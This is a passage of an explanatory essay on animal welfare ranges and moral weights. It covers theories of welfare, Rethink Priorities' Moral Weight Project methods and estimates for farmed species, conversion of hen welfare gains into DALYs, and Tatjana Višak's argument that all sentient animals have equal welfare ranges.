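# Welfare ranges and moral weights under hedonist, desire and objective list theories, and how to combine them

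## What a welfare range is and how it becomes a moral weight

A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an individual can be in. Researchers who compare benefits to members of different species usually express it as a fraction of the human range, so an animal with a welfare range of 0.5 has a range half as wide as a human's. Suppose a foundation can either buy bed nets against malaria or fund campaigns that press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. To judge which does more good, it needs some rate of exchange between benefits to humans and benefits to hens.

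A lot of charitable funding depends on that rate. In *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted*, the philosopher Bob Fischer (2023) quotes an estimate by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that the hen campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the top global health charities if a year of chicken life counts as much as a year of human life. If a chicken counts for next to nothing, the campaigns are a poor use of the money.

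### Three accounts of what welfare is

Welfare, or well-being, consists of what is good or bad for an individual in itself. Something can be good without being good for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Money is not part of welfare either, because it is good for people only as a means to other things. Philosophers have long disagreed about what is good for individuals in itself, and they usually sort the answers into hedonism, desire theory and objective list theory.

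Hedonists hold that welfare consists only of "valenced" experience, meaning conscious experience that feels good or bad. Jeremy Bentham measured an experience by its intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of basic animal pleasure. On Bentham's view, a hen's welfare range depends on how intensely she can feel good or bad. A follower of Mill would add that humans have pleasures no hen can experience. The best-known objection to both versions of hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person whatever experiences they liked best for the rest of their life. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, so they seem to want something besides good experiences.

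According to desire theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants, and stronger desires count for more. This explains the refusal, since a person who wants to write a great novel does not get what they want by hallucinating one. Economists adopted the theory because they can observe choices but not pleasures. Derek Parfit raised a problem for it by imagining someone who takes up a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning, which is always easy to satisfy. If welfare were simply the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction would keep making that person's life better. Some desire theorists reply by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, others by counting only the desires that a fully informed person would have. Under desire theory, an animal's welfare range would depend on what it can want and how strongly.

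Objective list theorists think that certain things are good for an individual whether or not the individual wants them. Their lists nearly always include pleasure, and often knowledge and friendship. Perfectionists, following Aristotle, explain the list by saying that its items perfect the nature of the creature that has them, while other list theorists see no need for a common explanation. Critics find the approach elitist because it can count something as a benefit to a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Fewer items on the list tend to apply to animals. A solitary octopus probably has no friends, and a frog is unlikely to become wise, so both may be unable to reach the highest levels of welfare.

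Hedonist, desire and objective list theories disagree primarily about human welfare, but for many human decisions the disagreement hardly matters, because people tend to enjoy and want the things on the objective list. The choice of theory matters more when comparing species. Fischer expects the differences between human and animal welfare ranges to be much smaller under a simple hedonism than under an ordinary objective list theory.

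Any single ratio between a hen's range and a human's also presupposes that the same theory of welfare is true of both. Most philosophers accept this view, which is called invariabilism. Some, including Christine Korsgaard, would allow one theory for humans and another for other animals. If they are right, it is unclear what a ratio between the two ranges would measure. A welfare range also requires welfare to come in amounts. The chapter *Well-being, Ill-being, and everything in between* discusses whether it does, and the answer depends on the theory. Amounts are easy to define under simple hedonism. Under desire theory, it is unclear whether satisfaction counts in absolute or relative terms, and so whether an animal with three desires, all satisfied, fares as well as a person with three hundred, all satisfied.

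### The range and its neighbours

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, largely shaped the vocabulary now in use. Its Moral Weight Project, which Fischer led from 2021 to 2023, set out to compare 11 farmed species with humans. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* defines an individual's welfare range as the difference between the best and worst welfare states that the individual can realise at a time, with the best represented by a positive number and the worst by a negative one. The individual's capacity for welfare is this range multiplied by lifespan.

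An individual's welfare level is where it stands within its welfare range. A pig on a sanctuary and a pig in a crate may have the same range but very different levels, so knowing that a species has a wide range doesn't show whether its members are doing well or badly. Strictly, only individuals have ranges. "The chicken's range" is shorthand for the average among chickens, and some chickens will have a wider range.

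The phrase "at a time" leaves the length of time open. The worst possible second is worse than an average second of the worst possible minute, because no creature stays at an extreme for long. A welfare range measured over seconds will therefore be wider than one measured over months. The choice of length affects comparisons between species unless their extremes fade at the same rate, and there is no particular reason to expect that they do.

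The width of a range is also different from the number of steps in it. *The acuity problem*, an essay on comparing animals' feelings, describes an imaginary man, Loïc, who can feel the slight unpleasantness of walking into a room that is a bit too warm and can feel excruciating agony, but nothing in between. Loïc can tell very few levels of pain apart, yet his range is as wide as anyone's. An experimenter who finds that a fish distinguishes four grades of discomfort has learned something about the number of steps in its range, but needs further argument to conclude anything about the width.

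### What "can" covers

What counts as "the best state it can be in" depends on which possibilities "can" includes. Suppose genetic engineers could one day breed a pig whose brain produced pleasures far beyond anything a creature has felt so far. If that possibility counts, pigs can be extremely well off, but this doesn't help anyone decide how to treat the pigs that exist. If we instead hold fixed that a particular sow will spend her whole life in a gestation crate, her life can only go badly, and her range includes only the misery she actually has. This reading is no use either, because it leaves out the much better life she could have outside the crate, which is what makes the crate so bad for her.

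The philosopher Peter Vallentyne's distinction between a capacity and a potential helps clarify the generous sense. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece, given lessons and practice, but only a few have the capacity to do it now. A welfare range concerns capacity. It should include the ordinary variation among typical members of a species and exclude creatures whose nature someone has altered. *Weighing animal welfare* (2024), the Moral Weight Project book edited by Fischer, uses the working phrase "realistic biological possibilities", which means roughly the ways things could turn out for an individual given what biologists know about its kind.

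This boundary is rough and leaves some cases open. "Ordinary" cannot mean statistically usual, because most pigs and hens now live on farms, and that definition would count the crate as ordinary. Captive animals that get puzzles to solve may reach states that their wild relatives never do. The same problem arises for humans, because art, schooling and medicine have changed what a normal human life contains. If they have raised the top of the human scale, every animal's range has shrunk as a fraction of the human one, even though the animals have not changed.

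For its calculations, Rethink Priorities defines the "best" human state as the average welfare level of the average human in full health, which is far below peak pleasure. A healthy parent holding a newborn child, for example, is well above it. Rethink Priorities chose this level because the unit it wants to convert into represents a year of healthy life. If peak pleasure were the top of the human scale, nobody could say how far up the scale a healthy year lies. By analogy, the best state for a hen is the average welfare of an average hen in full health.

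The choice is sensible for bookkeeping, but it fits poorly with how Rethink Priorities estimates the ranges, which is by looking for evidence of the most intense pleasures and pains each animal can have. That evidence does not show how an animal ordinarily feels, and a ratio of peaks equals a ratio of healthy averages only if the average is the same fraction of the peak in both species. Suppose human pleasure peaks at 100 and averages 20 in full health, while a hen's peaks at 10 and averages 4. The hen's figure is then 0.1 by peaks but 0.2 by healthy averages.

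### When a range is a moral weight

A moral weight is a rate of exchange between benefits to animals and benefits to humans. Fischer's *New Open Access Book*, the announcement of the 2024 volume, describes it as the adjustment that makes the estimated impacts of animal-focused and human-focused programmes comparable. It should capture the point at which people ought to be indifferent between the two benefits. A survey asking how many hens' comfort people would trade for a year of human life would show only which trades they say they would make.

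A welfare range can serve as a moral weight only if the theory of welfare is fixed, equal amounts of welfare count equally no matter who has them (a view called unitarianism), and the goal is to maximize total welfare across individuals. Rethink Priorities meets these conditions by assuming hedonism, unitarianism and utilitarianism. Under these assumptions, an animal matters more in a calculation only because more welfare is at stake for it.

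Changing these premises changes the moral weight. Replacing hedonism with a theory on which knowledge or friendship also counts probably widens the human range relative to the hen's, though Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* puts the likely change at less than tenfold. Hierarchicalism, the alternative to unitarianism, holds that the same amount of welfare counts for more in some individuals than in others, so the range must be multiplied by a second factor, for moral status, to get the weight. Prioritarians reject simple addition and give extra importance to benefits for the worse off. On their view, the value of a gain depends on how badly off the animal was, so there is no fixed rate of exchange. Some philosophers depart further from addition and doubt that any number of small benefits to hens could outweigh one human life.

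### From a hen's year to a DALY

The human side of the exchange is usually measured in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is the loss of one year of human life in full health. Health economists calculate DALYs by adding the years people lose through early death to the years they live with a condition, with those years scaled by a severity score between zero and one. A broken thigh bone scores about 0.3. The number of DALYs averted is then the common measure of success for charities as different as a deworming programme and a surgical clinic.

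Fischer identifies two problems with scoring hens in the same way. DALYs measure health, while animal scientists try to measure welfare, and a healthy person can still have low welfare, for example when grieving. The more serious problem is the assumption that a hen with a broken keel, or breastbone, is about as badly off as a human with a broken leg. Most hens in conventional cages have keel fractures, so on this assumption a caged year might score at least 0.3, making it at least as bad as the loss of nearly four months of healthy human life. But if hens can realise far less welfare than humans, the right score might be 0.00003.

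An assessment of a hen's life shows how she is doing relative to the best and worst possible for her, and her welfare range converts that into human terms. Rethink Priorities gives a worked example with illustrative numbers (its published median for chickens, 0.332, is higher than the example's figure).

Suppose the human welfare range runs from -50 to 50 and the hen's from -5 to 5, with zero as the neutral point, where life is neither good nor bad for the one living it. The hen's range is then 10% of the human's. Over a year in a conventional cage, the average hen's welfare is halfway from neutral to the bottom of her range, at -2.5. In a cage-free barn it is a quarter of the way down, at -1.25, so moving to the barn gains her 1.25 units for the year. Averting one DALY adds a year at the top of the human range in place of no life at all, a gain of 50 units. The move therefore averts 1.25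 ÷ 50 = 0.025 DALYs per hen per year, and 40 hens who spend a year in the barn instead of the cage together gain as much welfare as one additional year of healthy human life.

So far both ranges have been symmetrical, so each creature can be as badly off as it can be well off. Fischer suspects that this is unfair to animals, because their worst possible welfare may be further from zero than their best. If the hen's range instead runs from -9 to 1, it is still 10 units long and 10% of the human range. Going from half as badly off as possible to a quarter now takes the hen from -4.5 to -2.25, a gain of 2.25 units. Dividing by 50 gives 0.045 DALYs, nearly twice the earlier figure.

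The human scale can be lopsided too. The DALY framework doesn't allow for states worse than death, so it in effect gives humans a range from 0 to 100. A healthy year is then worth 100 units, so every hen's gain is divided by twice as much as before, and the result for the lopsided hen is 2.25 ÷ 100 = 0.0225.

| DALYs averted per hen-year | Human range -50 to 50 | Human range 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
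| Hen range -5 to 5 (gain of 1.25) | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Hen range -9 to 1 (gain of 2.25) | 0.045 | 0.0225 |

The relative welfare range is 10% in every cell of the table, yet the largest result is 3.6 times the smallest. The table also explains why Fischer's 2023 article and the project's introduction both give 0.0125 for the symmetrical hen, half of the figure that Rethink Priorities gave later. The lower number is correct for humans whose welfare ranges from 0 to 100, and both texts grant the DALY framework's assumption that no human state is worse than death. Fischer adds in the article that accepting this assumption makes no difference, but it halves the hen's figure.

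All four cells follow from one formula:

DALYs averted per animal-year = s × r × (n ÷ p)

Here s is the share of the animal's negative range that the reform removes (0.25 for the hen), r is the relative welfare range (0.1), n is the fraction of the animal's range that lies below neutral, and p is the fraction of the human range that lies above neutral. If both ranges are symmetric around neutral, n and p are both one half and cancel out. Otherwise they affect the result as much as r does, and a published welfare range does not include them.

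### How much rests on symmetry

"Symmetry" can refer to two different claims. Valence symmetry, which the Moral Weight Project assumes, is the claim in the theory of welfare that a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity change welfare by equal amounts. The symmetry in the hen example is the biological claim that the worst a hen can feel is as intense as the best she can feel. One can accept valence symmetry and still think that hens evolved to feel much stronger pains than pleasures.

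It is harder to believe that the scale is symmetrical when its top is ordinary good health, because the worst state is then only as bad as ordinary good health is good, and most people can imagine far worse. A commenter on the project's introduction had estimated that life in a conventional cage is 2.19 times as bad for a hen as full health is good for her. A symmetrical scale cannot represent that estimate, because it limits the ratio to 1. Fischer replied that the team was not attached to the assumption and had made it "purely to simplify the project". Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness calculator lets users enter their own skew.

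The "half" and the "quarter" in the example also need support. They are values on a ratio scale, where one state can be twice as bad as another, and most tools for assessing animals do not provide such a scale. Fischer explains in *Beyond ordinal scales* (2025) that a standard assessment grades welfare problems from A (none) to E (very severe) but does not measure how much worse an E is than a D. These grades are enough for a farmer deciding when to call the vet, but not for a calculation that multiplies the severity of a problem by a million birds.

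Economists who need to put a number on animal welfare have started to build their own indices. Fischer describes one by Espinosa based on the Five Freedoms, which are freedom from hunger and thirst, from discomfort, from pain and disease, and from fear, and freedom to behave normally. Violations of each freedom are scored from 0 (none) to 4 (very severe), and the animal's score is 1 minus the total divided by 15. An animal with no violations scores 1, one with severe violations (3 points) of all five freedoms scores 0, and one with very severe violations of all five scores −1/3. The worst possible life is therefore only a third as bad as the best is good, a skew that runs against Fischer's suspicion about animals. The index also counts every freedom equally and treats the step from moderate to mild as equal to the step from very severe to severe. Fischer calls such assumptions contentious,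 but he thinks animal scientists should help to improve these indices because governments will go on weighing costs and benefits regardless.

### Lifespan

The hen example compares one year with another, so it makes no difference how long hens live. Lifespan matters when comparing whole lives. Suppose an animal has a welfare range of 0.5 and lives 10 years, while a human has a range of 1 and lives 80 years. The animal's capacity for welfare is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the human's is 1 × 80 = 80. The animal therefore has 5 ÷ 80 = 0.0625, or one sixteenth, as much at stake over its lifetime as the human does, even though it has half as much at stake at any moment.

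The two figures are easy to confuse, partly because Rethink Priorities sometimes uses "moral weight" to mean capacity and then works with the range alone. It says its estimates don't mean that one person equals about three chickens, because the estimates cover how intense an animal's experiences are at a time and leave out how long it lives. Someone choosing between creating a human life and creating an animal life would need capacity, but donors rarely face that choice. They more often compare a year of less suffering for some hens with extra years of life for some people, which requires the range, the skew and an estimate of how the hens are doing now.

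## The hedonist account and its estimates for farmed animals

Several organisations that rank or fund animal charities take their welfare ranges from the Moral Weight Project, which assumed hedonism. On that theory, a pig's range is the distance between the most intense pleasure and the most intense pain it can feel. No instrument measures that distance, so the project inferred it from what biologists and psychologists know about how pigs learn, make decisions and respond to threats. It did the same for ten other farmed species.

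### Why count only pleasure and pain

The main philosophical argument for hedonism appeals to introspection. Someone who burns a hand can tell from the feeling itself that the pain is bad, without considering the trouble it causes later. Pleasure seems good in the same direct way. Introspection gives less support to other candidates for what is good in itself. For example, attending closely to what knowing something is like cannot settle whether knowledge is good apart from its uses and the satisfaction it brings. Hedonists can also explain why friendship and achievement look like separate goods, since both usually bring pleasure. The argument extends easily to animals. The badness of a burn does not seem to depend on a person's education or plans, so an equally intense pain would be just as bad for a pig.

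Critics of hedonism mostly accept that pleasure is good and pain is bad. They think other things matter too, and some deny that every pleasure benefits the person who has it, citing a sadist's enjoyment of cruelty. Both objections still leave pleasure and pain as part of welfare, so researchers have a reason to start with them even if hedonism is false. Rethink Priorities argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories, partly through the imaginary case of Tortured Tim, who has every other good but is in agony. It therefore thinks that rejecting hedonism might cut its welfare range estimates for animals by about two-thirds, but not by much more. A cut of that size would lower the estimate for chickens from 0.332 to about 0.11.

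Hedonism also makes the work manageable, because scientists have studied pain, fear and reward in animals for decades, often with human medicine in mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Fischer described how researchers starve fruit flies and deprive them of sleep to study depression, and praise the flies as a model because their neurology is so similar to ours. There is no comparable body of research on whether animals such as carp can achieve things. The same procedure could start from another theory. Fischer explained that under a desire theory, a researcher would look for traits that indicate stronger desires.

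Under hedonism, many of the differences between humans and other animals that people find most striking don't in themselves affect welfare ranges. Humans can feel nostalgia, stage fright and pride in a grandchild, and a hen presumably cannot. These additional feelings widen the human range only if they are more intense than the ones the hen has, or if feelings add up, so that maximal pain together with maximal shame is worse than maximal pain alone. Rethink Priorities doubts that they add up, because pain at its worst may take up all of a creature's attention. The team isn't certain, so it treated the breadth of an animal's emotional life as relevant evidence.

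Intelligence could affect intensity in either direction. A patient who understands a diagnosis can suffer more by dreading the coming months, but knowing that a procedure will end in two minutes can make it easier to bear. A dog that sees its owner packing a suitcase can't be reassured that the trip is short. Fischer mentioned a suggestion by Richard Dawkins that simpler animals may need stronger pain signals to keep them away from danger, because they learn and remember less. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, a report by Jason Schukraft, concluded that some aspects of cognitive sophistication go with a wider range of intensity and others with a narrower one. Schukraft thought that humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar ranges, and that no species is likely to have only extremely mild experiences. The report also found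 no good objective measure of intensity, so the project had to work from indirect evidence.

### From feelings to observable traits

The team began by asking what function pleasure and pain serve. If animals evolved to feel them because they serve some function, then animals that perform more of that function, or perform it in more complicated ways, may have a wider range of pleasure and pain. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (2023) sets out the same order of work for animal scientists, which is to choose a theory of welfare and then look for traits that the theory gives some reason to count.

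Scientists and philosophers have proposed several functions for valenced experience. Feelings may represent information that bears on survival. For example, a hen's fear may represent a shadow overhead as very bad. Feelings may also provide a common currency for decisions, which would let the hen weigh hunger against cold. Or they may help her learn by making what she just did feel good or bad. The team did not choose between these accounts. It listed more than 90 traits that bear on at least one of them and used each as a proxy, an observable sign of how wide an animal's welfare range might be. Some traits are cognitive, such as reversal learning, in which an animal stops making a response that used to bring a reward and switches to another. Others are closer to emotion, such as anxiety-like behaviour and parental care, and some are physiological.

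This is the weakest inference in the method. An animal that learns flexibly does not obviously feel more strongly than one that learns by rote, and if Dawkins is right, it may feel less strongly. The team also doubts some of its proxies. It kept them because each is relevant on some version of hedonism or some theory of valence, and because nobody has an independent measure of welfare ranges that would show which to drop. These are fair reasons to include a proxy but weaker reasons to give it the same weight as the others. The final calculation gives proxies that the team was highly confident about five times as much weight as the rest.

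### Scoring eleven species

The reviewers included comparative psychologists, entomologists, fish welfare researchers and a veterinarian, working with three philosophers. For each species and trait, they searched Google Scholar, recent review articles and then Web of Science. If nobody had studied the trait in that species, the reviewers looked for studies of its family and then its order, and used findings that seemed likely to generalise. They aimed to spend an hour on each pairing but often spent two or three.

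They then put each pairing into one of five categories according to how likely the species was to have the trait: likely no (up to 25%), lean no (25–50%), unknown (50%), lean yes (50–75%) and likely yes (above 75%). A consistency check found that honey bees had a "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C from the facts that A beats B and B beats C), while pigs had a "lean no". This was because the scientists who studied pigs had demanded stronger evidence than those who studied bees, so the team moved pigs up to "lean yes". New reviewers also rechecked 15% of the traits for each species. They changed a handful of unknowns to "lean yes", but never changed a yes to a no or a no to a yes.

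Unknowns were very common, especially for invertebrates. They were concentrated among the emotional traits, which is a problem because those traits are the closest to what a hedonist project is meant to measure. The unknowns were common partly because reviewers recorded "unknown" whenever they found no relevant literature, even where a biologist willing to guess might have leaned towards the trait being present or absent.

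The way the simulations treated unknown traits has a large effect on the results. The review defines "unknown" as a 50% chance that the animal has the trait, but Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* that the simulations counted every unknown as absent. Humans receive the full score on every trait. Each gap in the literature therefore lowers an animal's range, and animals that few people study lose the most. The team suspects that this is largely why carp and salmon score below pigs and chickens.

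There is also a bias in the other direction, because the review found very few negative results. This is partly because journals prefer positive findings and scientists tend to test for abilities they expect to find. A critic can reasonably say that many of these animals must lack many of these traits, so the estimates are too high. Rethink Priorities calls this a good objection and would accept a discount of 25% to 50%. It would not accept one of 90%, because animals have repeatedly turned out to have abilities that scientists doubted, so some of the unknowns will become positives.

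These two biases do not simply cancel. The shortage of negative results is most likely to inflate the figures for well-studied animals such as pigs, which have fewer unknowns to lower them. For crabs and shrimp, the penalty for missing research may well be larger.

The scoring is also crude. The reviewers estimated only whether an animal has a trait, not how much of it the animal has. A hen and a human both care for their young, so both can get full credit for parental care. Since humans already have the maximum score, this can only narrow the gap between them and other animals. Rethink Priorities accepts the limitation but replies that estimating how much more parental care humans show would probably introduce hidden assumptions that favour humans. This reply is convincing for parental care but less so for reversal learning, where experimenters can count how many trials an animal needs before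 it switches. The team agrees that a better version of the project would use such counts.

### Turning scores into ranges

Duffy's program converts the scores into numbers by simulation. For a trait that pigs "likely" have, it picks a random probability between 0.75 and 1, then uses that probability to determine whether pigs have the trait in that run. After doing this for every trait, it adds up the ones pigs have and compares the total with the human total. It repeats this 10,000 times for each species, and the spread of the results reflects how unsure the reviewers were.

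As an invented example of one run, suppose a model uses ten traits, two of which count five times as much as the rest. A human has all ten, for a total of 8 + (2 × 5) = 18. In this run, an animal has one of the two important traits and six of the eight ordinary ones, for a total of 5 + 6 = 11. Its welfare range is then 11 ÷ 18, or 0.61. If the model cubes both totals before dividing, the range is 0.23.

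The team used several formulas because nobody knows which one is right. The qualitative model divides the animal's total by the human total, as in the first calculation above. The high-confidence model with simple scoring does the same but leaves out every trait the team was less sure about. Cubing the totals increases the penalty for each missing trait. The higher-lower pleasures model is based on Mill's idea that greater cognitive ability makes more valuable experiences possible, so it favours humans. The undiluted experiences model divides an animal's score on hedonic traits by its score on cognitive ones, on the theory that clever animals can soften their feelings by reasoning about them. This model can give an animal a wider welfare range than a human.

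The team had started with twelve models and left out four. The equality model, which gives every species the same range, could seem biased in favour of animals. The quantitative model relied on numerical measurements, too many of which were missing. The grouped proxy model and the JND model required assumptions beyond the project's main ones. (A JND, or just-noticeable difference, is the smallest change that a subject can detect.) Neuron counts remained as a separate, ninth model, even though the team had argued that they are a poor guide to welfare. Rethink Priorities describes including them as a kind of compromise with people who trust them more.

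The models give very different welfare ranges for pigs. Under the neuron-count model, a pig's range is 0.005 of a human's, because a pig has about half a percent as many neurons. The higher-lower pleasures model gives 0.23 to 0.49. The undiluted experiences model produces the highest values, which bring the pig's 95th percentile to 1.03, slightly more than a human's range. From bottom to top, the estimates differ by a factor of nearly 200. More research on pigs would do little to narrow this gap, because the models make different assumptions about how traits relate to feelings.

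Duffy combined the nine models by giving each an equal chance of being correct and drawing 10,000 values from the mixture. Neuron counts make up one-ninth of the mixture, or 11%, and their values are far lower than those of the other models, so the 5th percentile always falls among them. Including neuron counts lowers the pig's 5th percentile from 0.199 to 0.005, but its median only from 0.565 to 0.512. The pig's range is given as 0.005 to 1.03, but the probability is spread unevenly. About 11% of it is at roughly 0.005, only about 4% is between there and 0.2, and the rest is above 0.2.

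Under most of the models, vertebrates are within a factor of ten of humans. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models are all based on the same literature review and a formula based on the share of traits an animal has will rarely produce a small number. An animal falls below 0.1 on the qualitative model only if it lacks more than nine-tenths of the weighted traits, or more than half with cubing. A critic who thinks that a hen's worst pain is a thousandth as intense as a person's could accept every entry in the literature review and still reject the scoring rule.

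### Adjusting for speed and for sentience

The project then made two adjustments. One allows for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than humans do. If a bird has more moments of experience in each second than a person, a second of agony contains more suffering for the bird. The evidence comes from critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. Animals that still see separate flashes when a human sees a steady light may perceive the world faster.

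Schukraft estimated a 70% chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, and a 40% chance that flicker-fusion frequency roughly tracks that rate. Duffy multiplied the two to get 28% and used this as the weight for the adjustment. If an animal's flicker-fusion frequency is twice the human one, its range is therefore multiplied by 0.72 + (0.28 × 2) = 1.28. This adjustment is small compared with the disagreement between models. The adjusted range measures welfare per second of clock time, and no longer just the intensity of a feeling.

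The other, much larger adjustment is for the probability of sentience, which here means the ability to have valenced experience. An animal that isn't sentient has no welfare range, so the team multiplied each range by the probability that the species is sentient. It started with probabilities that Marcus Davis, Daniela Waldhorn and Peter Wildeford had estimated in 2019, then updated them using a separate list of traits that bear on sentience.

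The update had to deal with the fact that humans do many clever things unconsciously. If a person can acquire a conditioned reflex without being aware of it, the same reflex in a fly is poor evidence that the fly feels anything. So Duffy compared each animal's total with the total for mental processes that sometimes run unconsciously in humans:

probability of sentience = starting probability × (a ÷ u)^¼

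Here a is the animal's total and u is the total for unconscious human processes. If the two are equal, the probability does not change. If the animal's total is twice as high, the probability rises by about 19%, such as from 0.40 to 0.48. Duffy calls the exponent of a quarter somewhat arbitrary and thinks a half or a sixth would be just as defensible. Because the exponent is small, the starting probabilities largely determine the final ones.

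The 2019 estimates did not cover pigs, carp, salmon, black soldier flies or silkworms, so the team used the starting probabilities of species it considered similar. It gave pigs the figures for cows, and silkworms the figures for earthworms. Carp and salmon received the figures for crabs, which had a median of 0.31. The update raised this only to 0.33, whereas the final median for chickens is 0.90. The published range for carp therefore depends heavily on three researchers' judgments about crabs.

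Rethink Priorities invites readers who disagree with its probabilities of sentience to substitute their own. It sees no good argument for going below 30% for pigs, chickens, carp or salmon, or below 1% for the invertebrates in the study. Someone who thinks carp are almost certainly sentient would need to roughly double the carp figure.

### The estimates

Rethink Priorities published its estimates in January 2023 and revised them in *Weighing Animal Welfare*. According to *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?*, an analysis that applies the figures to food choices, Fischer has since said that the organisation now stands behind only what is in the book. The table compares the book's means for six species with the earlier means and medians. (The 2023 means come from Duffy's document, whose medians differ slightly from the published ones.)

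| Species | 2024 mean | 2023 mean | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.44 | 0.484 | 0.515 |
| Chickens | 0.40 | 0.326 | 0.332 |
| Octopuses | 0.27 | 0.349 | 0.213 |
| Carp | 0.24 | 0.175 | 0.089 |
| Shrimp | 0.27 or 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.031 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.073 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

People citing the book have given two different figures for shrimp. Both could be right if one is the mean and the other the median, since the mean of the 2023 distribution for shrimp was also several times the median.

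Pigs and chickens now have almost the same estimate, and the estimates for the smaller animals have risen. Between the 2023 means and the new means, carp rose by a factor of about 1.4 and black soldier flies by about 1.7. But the headline figures in 2023 were medians, and replacing those with the new means multiplies the value of carp by 2.7 and that of black soldier flies by 5.6. Fischer describes the basic methodology as unchanged, so the differences presumably come from the inputs. Higher probabilities of sentience for the smaller animals would produce this pattern. The book also drops silkworms, which are larvae. Fischer had included them in 2023 mainly to see what the model would imply for an animal it was not designed for.

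The 2023 release covers all eleven species and gives the spread of the results.

| Species (January 2023) | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
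| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

For shrimp, the choice between the mean and the median matters more than most of the philosophical assumptions. The 2023 mean is about six times the median because a few models give shrimp a very wide welfare range. A funder who wants to maximise expected welfare should multiply by the mean, but many users of the 2023 table will take the median because it is the table's central figure. The mean is also problematic because it depends on fixing the human value at 1 in every run.

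Bees rank above salmon in the 2023 table, which many readers found absurd. Rethink Priorities finds it implausible too. It kept the result because it worries about a bias towards vertebrates, bees have impressive abilities, and it knew no principled way to correct the scores. It also points out that the two distributions overlap so much that the ranking means little.

Duffy's figures suggest a simpler explanation. Dividing a species' mean range by its mean probability of sentience gives a rough estimate of the range if the species were certainly sentient. The result is 0.32 for bees and 0.30 for salmon, nearly a tie. Part of the small difference between the published means comes from the probability of sentience, which for salmon began as an estimate for crabs. A reader who is more confident that fish feel pain than that bees do can reverse the order by changing only the probabilities of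 sentience.

The same division gives about 0.52 for pigs, 0.39 for carp, 0.37 for chickens and 0.15 for black soldier flies. These figures are approximate, because the simulations used some of the same traits for both sentience and range. Pigs score about 3.5 times as high as black soldier flies on this measure, compared with 11 times in the 2023 means. Doubt about whether the fly feels anything therefore accounts for a factor of about three. The remaining factor of about 3.5 comes from the fly's lower score on the proxies, which partly reflects missing research.

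Fischer and his colleagues put more trust in some broad claims than in any of the individual numbers, which they call placeholders. Fischer also presents the book's results as tentative and as a proof of concept. The broad claims all assume that hedonism is true and that the animals are sentient. The team gives a credence of 0.7 to the claim that none of the four vertebrates has a welfare range more than double that of any other. The rough figures above fit this, with pigs at 0.52 and salmon at 0.30. The team gives 0.65 to the claim that the four vertebrates' ranges are within a factor of ten of humans', and 0.6 to the claim that all the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of a hundred of the vertebrates'.

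These credences are lower than the simulations alone would suggest. In the 2023 mixture, only a little over a tenth of the probability for pigs lies below 0.1, even after the discount for possible lack of sentience. Yet the team leaves a 35% chance that the welfare range of at least one of the four vertebrates differs from that of humans by more than a factor of ten. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is for pigs alone and the second is for four species. But Duffy explains that some gap is to be expected, because the percentiles assume the method is right and reflect only uncertainty about which traits animals have and which model is correct.

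The team expects that better evidence about the proxies could change the estimates considerably. If reversal learning turned out to have ten levels and shrimp reached only the second, shrimp would lose most of the credit they now receive for it. Finding that a self-concept matters ten times as much as parental care would change the results for every species.

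## The view that all sentient animals have the same welfare range

In *Capacity for Welfare across Species* (2022), Tatjana Višak argues that every sentient animal has the same welfare range. Most philosophers would expect other animals to have smaller ranges than humans, as they do in all of the Moral Weight Project's central estimates. Višak accepts that species differ greatly in what they can think and feel, but denies that these differences determine how well or badly off an animal can be. Her earlier chapter, *Cross-Species Comparisons of Welfare* (2017), claimed that dogs and squirrels at their best fare as well as humans at theirs.

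Višak calls her position EQU, for equal capacity, and the usual view DIF, for different capacity. Both concern welfare at a given moment, so her "capacity for welfare" means the same as "welfare range". She treats lifespan separately.

### The case against different ranges

In part of the book, Višak criticises philosophers who think that humans can have more welfare than other animals. Shelly Kagan, for example, starts from an objective list and thinks that animals with greater cognitive abilities are generally better off because they can have friendships and achievements. Višak asks why a solitary animal should be worse off than a social one merely because it has no close relationships. An octopus that has no use for company does not seem to be missing anything. She responds similarly to Mill's higher pleasures and to Peter Singer's appeal to preferences about one's life as a whole. She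 agrees that the animal lacks the relevant ability but doubts that this makes any difference to its welfare.

Višak concedes that these arguments are not conclusive, according to Catia Faria's (2024) review of her book, but they have persuaded two of her critics. In their own review, Fischer and Timmerman (2024) reject her positive case for EQU but agree that the arguments she criticises do not refute it. Most of the philosophers who made those arguments had assumed that welfare ranges differ and were trying to explain how. Timmerman also wrote a chapter on whether all welfare ranges are the same for *Weighing Animal Welfare*, which Fischer edited.

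This part of Višak's argument therefore holds, but it only removes a presumption against her view. Kagan can also answer the question about the octopus. Objective list theorists already believe that people can be worse off for lacking goods they don't want, and can say the same of an octopus.

### Welfare as a share of what is attainable

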